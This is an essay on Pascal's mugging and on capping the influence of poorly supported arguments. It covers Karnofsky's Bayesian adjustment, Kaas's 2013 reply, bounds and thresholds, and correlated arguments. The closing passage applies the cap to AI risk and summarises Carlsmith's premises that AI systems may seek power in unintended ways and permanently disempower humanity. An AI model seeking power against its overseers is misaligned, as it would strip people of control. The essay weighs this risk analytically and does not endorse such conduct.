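Better evidence raises the ceiling. If the error is X/k, the adjusted value peaks at k/2, when X equals k. The number k therefore measures robustness. In the last column, k is 10 and the peak is 5. In a follow-up on the GiveWell blog in November 2011, Karnofsky showed how a donor might raise k. If several independent estimates all come to X, each with an error of X, their combined error is X divided by the square root of their number. Four such estimates double the ceiling from 0.5 to 1, and 100 raise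 it to 5. He concluded that when information is poor, donors should improve it instead of looking for the highest estimate. He added that cost-effectiveness estimates are rarely independent, because they tend to share data and assumptions.

The philosopher Toby Ord doubted in the comments that the error grows as fast as the estimate, and suggested X/2 or the square root of X instead. An error of X/2 only raises the ceiling to 1. With an error of the square root of X, the adjusted value is X/(1 + X), which rises toward 1 and never falls, so it is a cap in the ordinary sense. If the error grows any more slowly than the square root, the adjusted value has no ceiling.

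Karnofsky replied that the error has to grow in proportion to the estimate to keep the chance that the right answer is zero or less at about 16 percent. This is a good defence for rough guesses. If the error were the square root of the estimate, an estimate of 10,000 would have an error of only 100, and the chance that the right answer was zero or less would be almost zero. People could then make a guess more trustworthy just by making it bigger. Karnofsky's own test was a calculation for bednets, where he would have immediately suspected a mistake if the result had been $0.0001 per life saved.

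Another commenter, Ron Noble, objected that a bell curve spreads error equally in both directions. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 leaves about a 2 percent chance that the charity's true value is minus 1,000 or worse, so the better a charity looks, the more likely it is to be a disaster. Karnofsky answered that this oddity comes from the bell curve and goes away on a logarithmic scale. He also admitted that his assumption can't be exactly right, since it makes very low estimates extremely precise.

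Karnofsky's model does explain what is wrong with flat discounts. Someone who gives an estimate of X a 99.99 percent chance of being worthless still values it at X/10,000. When X is 100, that value is 0.01, the same as in his model. When X is 1,000,000, it is 100, while his model gives one millionth. The flat discount assumes that an estimate of a million is as likely to be correct as an estimate of 100.

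### Combining several models

In 2014 Karnofsky extended the formula to any number of models. Each model gives the action an expected value, e. Each also has an uncertainty, u, which is the standard deviation of the values it might give if somebody corrected it and filled in what it leaves out. The combined expected value is

Σ(e/u²) / Σ(1/u²)

where Σ means adding up over all the models. Each model's weight is one divided by the square of its uncertainty. If one model is the prior, with a value of 0 and an uncertainty of 1, and the other is an estimate X with an uncertainty of s, the formula reduces to the one from 2011.

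It therefore has the same gap. Karnofsky is right that uncertain models carry less weight whatever they conclude, but a model's effect on the answer is its weight multiplied by its value. A model with an uncertainty of 1,000 gets about a millionth of the weight when combined with the prior, but if its value is 10^12, it still moves the answer to about a million. The formula produces a cap only if the model's uncertainty, u, rises along with its value, e.

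Beckstead tried the formula on two models in the comments on the GiveWell post about cluster thinking. One gives a value of 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and the other gives 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100:

(1,000/10² + 10,000/100²) / (1/10² + 1/100²) = 11 / 0.0101 ≈ 1,089

He thought the answer should be much closer to 10,000, because the model with that value makes anything near 1,000 practically impossible. Swapping the two uncertainties raises the answer to about 9,911.

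Karnofsky found 1,089 reasonable because, although both models are confident, the one that gives 1,000 is far more so. He thought the example seemed wrong only because it is strange, with almost no overlap between the two models. He is right about the relative confidence, but 1,089 is about 9 standard deviations from one model's value and 89 from the other's, so if either model is right, the combined answer is wrong. In the same discussion, Cotton-Barratt drew the better conclusion that when two confident models disagree this badly, the truth is unlikely to lie in between and one of them has probably failed.

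Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about a chart in the 2011 post, in which a prior centred on 0 and an estimate of 10, each with a spread of 1, combine to give 5. Under either curve alone, 5 is extremely unlikely. He thought that anyone who got this result should admit to being confused and recheck the inputs. Other readers defended the chart as an artificial example, meant only to show how the adjustment works.

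Beckstead asked why Karnofsky didn't give each model a probability of being correct and take the weighted average, which would be 5,500 if the two models were equally likely. Karnofsky answered that this suits rival theories when exactly one is true, but his perspectives are different ways of looking at the same decision and can all contain some truth. Beckstead's method also wouldn't cap a model's influence, because a model with a one in a million chance of being correct and a value of 10^12 would add a million to the average.

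GiveWell faced this choice when estimating the benefit of water treatment. It had limited the estimate with an arbitrary cut-off, and *GiveWell’s Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023) discusses a critique that replaced the cut-off with an average of two models, one based on direct evidence and one on indirect evidence. Averaging still requires a judgment, now about the weights, even though it looks more principled than a cut-off. Depending on the weights, the average can put the benefit anywhere from about 50 percent below GiveWell's old figure to about 40 percent above it. For one programme the critics' result was about 20 percent lower, largely because the indirect model had the smaller variance and so received three-quarters of the weight.

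GiveWell also adjusts its inputs. According to its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, staff reduce doubtful figures, such as the measured effect of vitamin A supplements, to more plausible levels before calculating. They do this because of the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest of many noisy estimates to be too high. This is sensible, but like a sequence thinker's discounts, it isn't a cap. Karnofsky's 2014 method adjusts the final expected value instead.

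### Medians and means

Critics of the 2011 model suspected that its results depended on the bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. So in 2014 Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, who helped with the mathematics, built a worked example from curves with very fat tails, in which extreme values are much more common. Cotton-Barratt noticed that the figures they called expected values were medians.

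The median is the middle of the range of possibilities, while the expected value is the mean. The difference matters a great deal for long shots. A lottery ticket has a median prize of zero however large the jackpot is, so it is easy to keep huge, improbable payoffs from affecting a median. The Pascalian charge is about means. Karnofsky added a disclaimer and, on 24 July 2014, supplied both sets of figures:

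| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 22,545 | 156,373,660,163 |
| Model 2 | 1,456 | 2,463 |
| Model 3 | 512 | 2,495 |
| All three combined | 961 | 5,289 |
| Combined, after making a model more robust | 6,569 | 11,674 |
| Combined, after making model 1 far more optimistic and far less certain | 896 | 5,310 |

Cotton-Barratt replied that the wildly optimistic version of model 1 had lowered the median but more than doubled the mean, which would have been a serious problem. But in the posted figures, that change raised the mean only from 5,289 to 5,310. The mean doubled only when a model became more robust, as a cluster thinker would want, so he seems to have mixed up the last two rows. Karnofsky was right that his example gives the same lesson with means as with medians. Model 1 has a mean of 156 billion, yet the combined mean is only about twice that of either other model.

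Cotton-Barratt's objection to the method of combination is stronger. Two natural ways to combine probability curves are to multiply them, which treats the models as independent, and to take their geometric mean, which treats them as highly dependent. Karnofsky had written that a model so uncertain that its curve is almost flat should have almost no effect. This is true of multiplication, since multiplying a curve by a constant doesn't change its shape, but the example used the geometric mean. For two models, one of them flat, this means taking the square root of the other curve, which fattens its tails. If the original curve falls as the inverse square of the value, its square root falls so slowly that the area under it is infinite, and the mean can end up almost anywhere. A model that contains no information could then change the decision completely. Steinhardt agreed that the claim was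 wrong for the geometric mean, and explained that they had switched from multiplication without revising the text.

### Claims on a logarithmic scale

Carl Shulman, who writes about existential risk, had already objected to the bell curve in 2011. Vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Under a bell curve, the chance that a charity is more than seven standard deviations above the average is one in hundreds of billions, so no amount of evidence could persuade anyone that a charity was 100 times as good as one in the top tenth. Someone who held that prior would have to deny, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination did far more good than usual.

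Karnofsky accepted that nobody should literally hold such a prior about lives saved. He suggested applying the same analysis to the logarithm of lives saved, which gives a log-normal prior. Each step on this scale multiplies the number of lives saved by the same factor, so very effective charities are rare but still plausible.

If the prior and the error have equal spreads on the logarithmic scale, the adjusted value lies halfway between the prior and the estimate, counted in powers of ten. A claim that a charity is 10^10 times as good as average shrinks to about 10^5, and a claim of 10^20 shrinks to about 10^10. These discounts are enormous, but they do not cap the claim, because every ten zeros added to it still add five zeros to the result. If the error's spread is three times the prior's, ten extra zeros add one. These figures are medians, and the means are higher, by a factor of about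 four if each spread is a factor of ten.

The ceiling returns if the error also grows in proportion to the claim on this scale, so that a claim of 10^10 is uncertain by ten orders of magnitude and a claim of 10^20 by twenty. Assuming that much uncertainty may be fair for a made-up number, but it is harsh for an estimate built from quantities people can check, such as how long Earth will stay habitable.

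### Rare charities and rare mistakes

Suppose an estimate puts a charity at 1,000 times the average. Either the charity is extraordinarily good or somebody has made an extraordinarily large mistake, and by Bayes's rule the less rare explanation is more probable. Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 worked out conditions under which this becomes exact. If the error has heavier tails than the prior, huge mistakes are more common than huge true values, and as the estimate grows more extreme, its effect on belief shrinks to nothing. If the prior has the heavier tails, people should believe the estimate. If both are bell curves, the result is a compromise between the prior and the estimate however far apart they are, which is why Beckstead's example produced an answer that neither model supports.

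*Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews 50 years of work on this subject. The proofs cover fairly simple cases, and O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that they don't yet extend to the complicated models statisticians use in practice. The proofs still show that Bayes's rule can discard an extreme claim without an added rule to ignore it.

Statisticians often use the result for the opposite purpose to Karnofsky's. Gagnon (2021) studies heavy-tailed priors as a way to stop mistaken prior beliefs from overriding the data. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi recommend them for clinical trials, because people may know a lot about the centre and spread of a prior but very little about its tails, and the outcome depends on the tails when the prior and the data conflict. They write that light-tailed priors may be called "dogmatic". Donors likewise know a lot from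 experience about ordinary donations, but almost nothing about how often one does a billion times as much good.

An extreme claim can affect the expected value even when people should no longer believe it, because the claimed benefit can grow as fast as its probability shrinks. Suppose that one charity in a million really does 1,000 times as much good as the average, and that one estimate in a thousand overstates an average charity by that much. An estimate of 1,000 times the average is then right about once in a thousand times, and the possibility that it is right adds about one average charity's worth of good to the expected value. If one charity in a trillion does a million times as much good as the average, and one estimate in a million overstates an average charity by that much, an estimate of a million is right about once in a million times. That is a thousand times less often than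 the first estimate, but it adds the same amount to the expected value and so has the same effect on the decision.

In general, a claim of X adds roughly X times the frequency of true values that large, divided by the frequency of mistakes that large. There is a cap if this amount stops growing as X rises. If bigger mistakes are no rarer than smaller ones, as when people can write down any number they like, true values must become rarer at least as fast as X rises. Karnofsky reached nearly the same condition in his replies on the GiveWell blog. He thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He expected his conclusions to hold for any reasonable prior that meets this condition, but said he hadn't proved it.

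So whether a cap follows from Bayes's rule depends on how often enormous claims turn out to be true and how often people make them by mistake. As historical evidence, Karnofsky wrote that back-of-the-envelope calculations could have predicted enormous value for many past actions, few of which worked out.

### The 2013 exchange

The most detailed reply is Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, paid for the work and so had a stake in the answer. Kaas nevertheless begins by explaining why Karnofsky's adjustment makes sense.

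He imagines a charity that wants to invent "metawidgets". Before any research, there is a 49.99 percent chance that metawidgets are impossible and worth 0, a 50 percent chance that they are mildly useful and worth 1, and a 0.01 percent chance that they cure lung cancer and are worth 100. The expected value is 0.51, with 0.5 from the chance that they are mildly useful and 0.01 from the chance that they cure lung cancer. An analyst then studies metawidgets. Half the time the analyst gets the right answer, and otherwise the analyst picks one of the three answers at random.

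Suppose the analysis gives a value of 100. That result is four times as likely if metawidgets are worth 100 as if they aren't, so that possibility now contributes about 0.04 to the total instead of 0.01. The total rises from 0.51 to about 0.54, whereas a donor who took the analysis literally would have expected 100.

The example works because a value of 100 had such a low prior probability. If the cure were worth 100,000 and had the same prior probability, it would contribute about 40 after the analysis and dominate the decision. Kaas's main argument is that Karnofsky's models discount existential risk charities only because they start from priors of this kind, and much more extreme ones. In the chart with an estimate of 10, the prior curve is only about 10^-22 as high at 10 as at its centre. When the error equals the estimate, the evidence favours the estimated value over zero by a factor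 of only 1.65, so it could hardly have outweighed that prior.

To show how extreme such a prior is, Kaas imagines a magic coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that people can protect, and is otherwise fair. Overcoming a prior of 10^-22 takes about 73 heads in a row, so someone who would begin to change their mind after a few dozen can't have started with a prior that low. The test is useful, though some people may need more heads to change their minds than he expects.

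Kaas also worries about counting the prior twice. Karnofsky's formula treats an estimate as a raw measurement, but its author may already have reduced it because it looked too good to be true. Suppose the raw figure is 10 and the prior and the error each have a spread of 1. A careful analyst would report 5. A reader who mistook this for a raw figure and adjusted it again would get 2.5. Kaas considers this problem less important than the choice of prior. It matters most for estimates by cautious people. Enthusiasts may not have adjusted theirs, in which case the reader's adjustment counts the prior only once.

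Kaas then tries a less extreme prior that still meets Karnofsky's condition, in which the chance that a charity saves at least X lives per million dollars is proportional to 1/X^1.5. One charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second group is 1,000 times rarer but does 100 times as much good, so a claim to be in it needs only about ten times stronger evidence to be worth as much as a claim to be in the first. That discount is small enough for ordinary research to overcome. Kaas adds that a donor can quickly rule out most of the million charities because they are obviously not candidates.

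The historical record counts against him less than Karnofsky might have hoped. If each ambitious project has a 10 percent chance of visible success, five in a row will fail 59 percent of the time. A short list of failed attempts to save the world is therefore weak evidence that the next one will fail. A long list would be stronger evidence, but neither writer counted the cases.

Karnofsky replied that Kaas had misunderstood the prior, which describes how good an action is compared with other available actions and so needn't make any particular future improbable. Someone can think it quite likely that humanity will have 10^30 descendants and still doubt that one charity is 10^30 times as good as another, because saving a child from malaria may also have small effects on the distant future. This answers Shulman's charge that a sceptical prior about charities implies that humanity is doomed.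 Counting these effects also narrows the gap between charities, though perhaps not by enough. Kaas had already estimated one of them, the boost that saving lives in poor countries gives to economic growth and eventually to space colonisation. He concluded that it would be a remarkable coincidence if aid were also the best way to make humanity safer.

Karnofsky also denied that a tiny prior makes people unresponsive to evidence. If someone says they will pick a random whole number between 1 and 10^100, each number has a tiny chance of coming up, yet it can be reasonable to believe them as soon as they report the result. Kaas used a similar example against Karnofsky, in which a traveller runs into an acquaintance abroad and gets enough evidence just by looking to overcome odds of billions to one.

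Both examples are correct, but neither shows how much to trust an enormous estimate. That depends less on the prior probability of an enormous effect than on how that probability compares with the chance of getting the same estimate by mistake. In both examples, the mistake that would produce the same evidence is also rare, because people seldom mistake a stranger for one particular acquaintance, and a person who misreports a random number has no reason to choose one number over another. Inflated estimates, however, are common, and they make a charity look good.

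Yudkowsky objected to applying scepticism to only one side of this comparison. He thought it inconsistent to take a prior of 10^-50 at face value and then dismiss strong evidence because people are generally overconfident, since whoever chose the prior might have been overconfident too. Overcoming that prior takes about 166 bits of evidence, equivalent to 166 independent observations that are each twice as likely if the claim is true than if it is false. He had written "just 166 bits", but agreed that "just" was a strange word when another commenter said this was a lot to ask of a novel argument. He didn't want AI risk work to depend on tiny probabilities in any case. In 2011 he had told colleagues to stop using such arguments, and said that people who couldn't argue for at least a medium probability of a large impact shouldn't bother.

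Karnofsky agreed with the title of Kaas's post, saying that Bayesian adjustment defeats an existential risk charity only if the charity makes no strong case that it can have an impact and relies on the size of the stake. He repeated this in 2014, writing that he had long considered work on global catastrophic risks promising and that his formulas couldn't by themselves tell anyone where to donate. At MIRI's request, he added that MIRI believed it was working on a high-probability risk. Kaas didn't think that donors should support whichever charity names the largest number. They still disagreed about how strong a charity's case has to be, and the formulas can't resolve that, because somebody has to judge how uncertain each estimate is before entering it.

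## What a cap does to the mugger, compared with other limits

The mugger's victim can judge in a moment how uncertain his estimate is, because he made up the probability on the spot, whereas judging the uncertainty of an estimate about a charity can take months.

### The mugging, step by step

Bostrom's mugger promises 10^18 happy days, Pascal gives him one chance in 10^16 of delivering them, and the expected gain is 100 days. Someone who uses a cap would question the 10^-16, because Pascal named it only when the mugger pressed him for a number and might as easily have said 10^-10 or 10^-30. The expected gain could then be anything from 100 million days to a trillionth of a day.

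Pascal can also draw on a lifetime of experience with strangers who ask for money. Karnofsky suggests a crude rule based on it, that giving them money is often a bad idea and rarely a good one. Pascal's estimate of the expected gain from paying the mugger spans 20 powers of ten, and he has no reason to prefer one value in that range to another. That estimate gives him almost no reason to depart from the rule, so he keeps his wallet.

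Karnofsky treats the charity that supposedly saves 10^50 lives the same way. If a donor is so unsure that the expected benefit might be anywhere from almost nothing to 10^49 lives, the best estimate stays close to the value of an ordinary donation. The donor can conclude that this charity probably isn't extraordinary without knowing what that value is.

None of this requires Pascal to call the mugger's story almost impossible. He lost his wallet by naming a probability and then feeling bound by it, and Karnofsky thinks such numbers often deserve little trust. Karnofsky would hesitate to bet at a million to one that there is no flying spaghetti monster behind his head, but only because he could lose so much money, not because he gives the monster one chance in a million. People can also be surer of a decision than of the probabilities behind it. Someone who can buy Apple shares at half the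 market price should buy them, even without knowing how likely the shares are to reach any particular price.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue with similar advice. Pascal's friend Arnauld tells him to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and the two discuss how far this would protect him from future muggers.

Uncertainty about the probability that the mugger will deliver protects Pascal only if some of the possible values of the offer are low enough to refuse. Suppose the mugger promises 10^40 days of life and Pascal still puts the probability between 10^-30 and 10^-10. The expected gain is between 10^10 and 10^30 days, so he should pay at any value in that range. To justify refusing as the promise grows, he has to widen his range to include lower probabilities.

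Karnofsky (2014), in *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"*, gives the story behind the three models he and Steinhardt combined. In the optimistic model, an investor, Alice, guesses that putting $1,000 into a friend's smartphone operating system would be worth $20,000 on average.

Raising her estimate to $10^50 barely changes the combined result. But Karnofsky holds fixed the probability that her estimate should have been only $20, so the estimate becomes vastly more uncertain as it rises. As in 2011, he assumes that the error grows with the size of the claim.

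The assumption fits the mugger's case, since he can add zeros to his figure at will without offering any new evidence. Cluster thinking gets the same result more directly, because it caps the weight of his argument regardless of the figure.

### Paying for a reliable long shot

Karnofsky finds it most interesting that refusing the mugging seems obviously right when a stranger makes the offer, but much less so when the probability is precise and reliable. He wants to be someone who would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, even if N is astronomically large, but who would refuse to give $1 to a stranger on the street who says it will save N lives.

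If N is 10^20, the chance is one in 10^19, roughly the chance that 63 fair coins all land heads, so the buyer will almost certainly save nobody. The expected benefit is still ten lives per dollar, however large N is. The vaccination charity in the earlier example needed $4,000 to save one life.

A cap lets Karnofsky give both answers because it depends on the evidence behind a probability. It would give the stranger's claim almost no weight even if he assigned it the same chance of one in 10^19. Kaczmarek uses a similar pair of cases in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*. In one, a shifty man asks for the narrator's pocket change in return for casting a magic spell to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord wants the change in return for medicine he is holding back, which would save millions of children. Kaczmarek proposes that rational people may ignore outlandish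 possibilities, which is narrower than letting them ignore all unlikely ones.

Reliable offers as extreme as Karnofsky's are hard to find outside thought experiments. Coin flips can give reliable odds of one in 10^19, but the buyer would also need good evidence that somebody will save 10^20 lives if every coin lands heads.

### Bounds and thresholds

Pascal could also refuse the mugger by limiting the numbers in his calculation. He could put a bound on value, so that beyond some point extra lives or happy days add almost nothing. Or he could ignore any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. Monton (2019) defends a modern version of this threshold in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He argues that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death, and that they should treat very small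 probabilities as zero whatever is at stake.

The table applies each limit to two cases, with the bound set at 10^12 lives and the threshold at one in a billion.

| Limit | What it limits | Well-established chance of one in 10^19 of saving 10^20 lives | Shaky 10 percent chance of saving a million lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on arguments | The influence of a poorly supported argument | Counts in full, as ten lives | Counts only up to the cap |
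| Bound on value | How much an outcome can be worth | Counts as a ten-millionth of a life | Counts in full, as 100,000 lives |
| Probability threshold | Which outcomes enter the calculation | Counts for nothing | Counts in full, as 100,000 lives |

In the first case, Karnofsky wants to pay for the reliable chance and refuse the stranger, and only the cap gives that answer. He thinks a bound on value may be appropriate too, but points out that it would not give that answer on its own.

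The second case matters more in practice. Few real arguments involve odds of one in 10^19, but many include a guessed probability of 10 percent. A bound or a threshold has no effect on that guess.

Both limits also protect Pascal less than they seem to, because they depend on the probability he assigns to the mugger's promise. With a bound of 10^12 happy days and a probability of 10^-16, the largest possible promise is worth 0.0001 of a day, and he refuses. If he had guessed 10^-10, it would have been worth 100 days and he would have paid. A threshold of one in a billion stops the mugger in both cases, but a more trusting Pascal who guessed one in a million would hand over almost anything.

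Thresholds also face the difficulty that an event's probability depends on how people describe the event. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on Pascal's mugging, an existential risk of one in 100 per century is also a risk of about one in 5 billion per minute. A person who ignores probabilities below one in a billion would act on the first description and ignore the second. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that every rule for ignoring improbable events depends in this way on how one divides up the possibilities.

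A more careful version of the threshold leaves out the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, which makes it less arbitrary. But it counts saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold as no better than saving one life with a probability just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure like this either produces its own extreme verdicts about long shots or makes preferences circular. Letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

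Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, derives a softer limit from a weak principle, stochastic dominance, which requires a person to choose one option over another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Tarsney shows that when people are very unsure how much value the world contains regardless of their choice, the principle requires them to take many ordinary gambles with a higher expected value, but not gambles that depend on minuscule probabilities of enormous prizes. Pascal may therefore either refuse the mugger or pay. Karnofsky could likewise turn down his reliable 10/N chance, because this limit depends on how small the probability is, not on how well established it is.

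The cap also has an awkward consequence. Robert Wiblin, commenting on GiveWell's cluster thinking post, imagined a charity promoting space colonisation that already has the top score for potential impact but still loses to another charity. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10^22 times larger than anyone thought. The charity's score can't rise, so the decision stays the same. Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner might well react the same way. That seems right if the doubt was about whether the charity could help people leave Earth, since a bigger universe is no evidence about that. But if the only doubt was about how much room there was in space, the cap should have risen with the discovery.

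### The devil's trades

Some of the trouble with these limits is unavoidable. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. In the paper's example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that has a 99.9 percent chance of giving ten years, then for one with a slightly lower chance of giving 100 years, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years if it works, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21.

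The chain is shorter if each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance by 1 percent of its current value:

| Trades accepted | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99 in 100 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 37 in 100 |
| 500 | 10^500 | 7 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 4 in 100,000 |
| 2,000 | 10^2,000 | 2 in a billion |

Someone who accepts all 2,000 trades gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night, even though each trade looks worthwhile and multiplies the expected number of happy years by 9.9.

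A person who takes every trade is reckless, meaning they would give up any certain good for any tiny chance of a large enough prize. A person who stops somewhere is timid, because at that point no prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance. The remaining option is to rank each ticket above the one before but not rank the last above the first, which is inconsistent.

The proof has the same steps as the story. If a person isn't timid, some larger prize will always make up for a slight drop in the chance of winning. A series of such trades can bring the chance as low as anyone likes. If the person's rankings are consistent, they must rank the final ticket above the first, which makes them reckless.

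Timidity has strange results even at ordinary odds. Suppose 10^10 happy years is close to the most that extra life can be worth. One coin toss gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10^80 happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone with this bound prefers the first, to avoid the extra second. Timid people's choices can also depend on how many happy lives exist in galaxies they will never affect, because those lives may already bring total value close to the bound.

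A bound also doesn't get rid of long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose recorded past is so good that the total value of the world is near its limit. Its historians can't quite rule out that an earlier generation faked the records to hide a terrible past. If the records are true, a benefit for everyone alive adds almost nothing to the total. So a policy that helps a few people only if the records are fake can be better than one that helps everyone alive only if they are true.

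Reckless people have the opposite problem, because on weak further assumptions they must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, even a certain one, as in Pascal's original wager.

A cap on arguments doesn't help with the devil, because he states his odds exactly and the story gives no reason to doubt them, so the evidence is as robust as it can be. Karnofsky would pay for a reliable 10/N chance, however large N is. That leans towards recklessness, although he would be giving up only a dollar. If he would also give up a million lives for a large enough prize at the same odds, he is reckless in the full sense. Anyone who dislikes that can combine the cap with a bound on value and accept the timidity that comes with it. People who disagree about the devil's last trade can still agree about the mugger, whose odds nobody knows.

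Cluster thinking can also lead to inconsistent rankings if people compare options two at a time. Suppose three charities rank A, B, C by cost estimates, B, C, A by expert opinion, and C, A, B by track record. If the three perspectives have equal weight, A beats B on two of them, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Adding up scores for all three charities at once avoids this inconsistency.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds to the paradox more bluntly, arguing that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can put it aside when huge values lead to bad results. That is a fair response to the case of the devil, since nobody is going to meet him. But donors who put the theory aside still have to choose between charities, and a cap is one proposed way to do so.

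### Many weak arguments at once

A cap limits each argument separately, so enough weak arguments can still decide the matter together. If each weak argument counts for at most one point and a solid argument on the other side counts for 30, then 31 weak ones can outweigh it.

Many weak arguments should sometimes add up to a strong case. If 20 independent arguments for a danger each have a 10 percent chance of being sound, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one is. But arguments are rarely independent, and several can fail together if they share a premise. In the comments at GiveWell in July 2014, Karnofsky conceded that his simplified model assumes independence and so exaggerates how much each extra perspective adds.

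That October another commenter, Colin Rust, supplied a formula that allows for correlation, the tendency of two estimates to be wrong together. Under this formula, if all the arguments are equally uncertain and every pair has the same correlation, r, then n arguments are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

| Correlation between any two arguments | What 100 arguments are worth | What 1,000 arguments are worth |
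|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the correlation between arguments is 0.1, no number of them is worth more than ten independent ones. In Karnofsky's 2011 model, 100 independent estimates raised the ceiling from 0.5 to 5. A hundred estimates with a correlation of 0.5 would raise it only to about 0.7.

The mugger gains little by telling a hundred different stories, because they all depend on his word. But in ordinary disputes nobody measures how correlated the arguments are, and an advocate can easily split one argument into ten. A sensible remedy is to cap the combined weight of all arguments that share a doubtful premise, as well as the weight of each argument.

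*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) studies a related problem. When a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct averages the theories' verdicts, a theory that seems very unlikely can dominate if the stakes it assigns are enormous. Taking the median prevents this completely. A trimmed mean, which leaves out a fixed share of the most extreme verdicts, prevents it only in part, because several extreme theories can together exceed the trimmed share, just as several shaky arguments can together exceed a cap. But the median doesn't reflect how much is at stake in the verdicts at either end.

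### A mugger with evidence

Bostrom's mugger only talks. A better one would bring evidence, and because the cap depends on robustness, it would then have to rise.

Suppose the mugger correctly names a four-digit number that Pascal has only thought of. A random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries, so this is strong evidence that the mugger didn't just guess. But a competent conjuror could do the same, so it is weak evidence of magic, and Pascal should barely change his estimate of whether the mugger can deliver the happy days he promised.

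Now suppose that the man turns the moon green for an hour and astronomers around the world confirm it. Pascal's experience of ordinary strangers is no longer much of a guide to this one, and he would be foolish to walk away. A cap lets him take the man seriously, which he couldn't do if he had started by giving the claim a probability of zero. But the green moon shows only that the man can do astonishing things. It doesn't show that he keeps his promises, or that he can provide 10^24 happy days rather than 10^18. Those parts of the claim are as weak as before, so the man still gains nothing by promising more days.

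The difficult cases lie in between. Karnofsky's three-level rule gives a swindler good reason to collect enough props, references and technical language to pass from one level to the next, much as investment fraudsters do for ordinary sums. The rule includes no numbers, so Pascal has to judge the evidence, and he should give most weight to what a swindler would find hard to fake.

### The complaints about stakes and guesses

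In principle, a cap answers form (d) of the Pascalian charge, the complaint that an enormous stake outweighs everything else, however weak the evidence. With a cap, a weak argument doesn't gain weight as its stake grows. An enormous stake can still settle a decision when the evidence is strong, as it does with the reliable 10/N chance. A critic who also objects to that is objecting to bets on tiny probabilities in general, and needs a bound or a threshold.

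The cap deals differently with form (c), the complaint that the probabilities are baseless guesses. It keeps a guess from controlling the decision, even a guess of 10 percent, which a bound or a threshold would allow. But it does so by accepting the critic's premise that baseless numbers deserve little influence. If the probabilities in the case for AI risk work are baseless, a person who applies the cap honestly will give that case very little weight.

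## The case for AI risk when every argument is capped

People who worry about AI point to a step-by-step argument about losing control, surveys of researchers, forecasts and the behaviour of AI systems themselves. If their case rested only on one guessed probability, capping the weight of each argument would settle the matter. Under a cap, none of these arguments is enough on its own, so the case depends on their combined weight.

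For this test, "serious risk" means at least a 1 percent chance that AI will, this century, kill more than a tenth of humanity or permanently take control away from people. This is a little broader than existential risk, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, but forecasters have published figures for deaths on that scale. The cap must also apply to the sceptics' arguments.

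### Six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks the worry into six premises. All concern the years up to 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. People will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research and persuasion.
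2. People will have strong incentives to build and use these systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, of more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

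Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, and the product was about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

If Carlsmith's six premises were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 61 percent to give 5 percent overall. Raising each to 68 percent would double the overall probability to about 10 percent. Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable", so the cap on its weight should be low.

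The conclusion that the risk exceeds 1 percent is more robust than the exact estimate. The product falls below 1 percent only if the premises' probabilities average less than 46 percent, and it falls to one in a million only if they average 10 percent. The estimate also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to make weapons.

Some of the premises are better supported now than in 2021. Carlsmith had to argue that people would want AI systems that act on their own. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that companies are using such systems to contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. Only arguments still support the fifth premise, on which everything else depends.

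### What researchers expect

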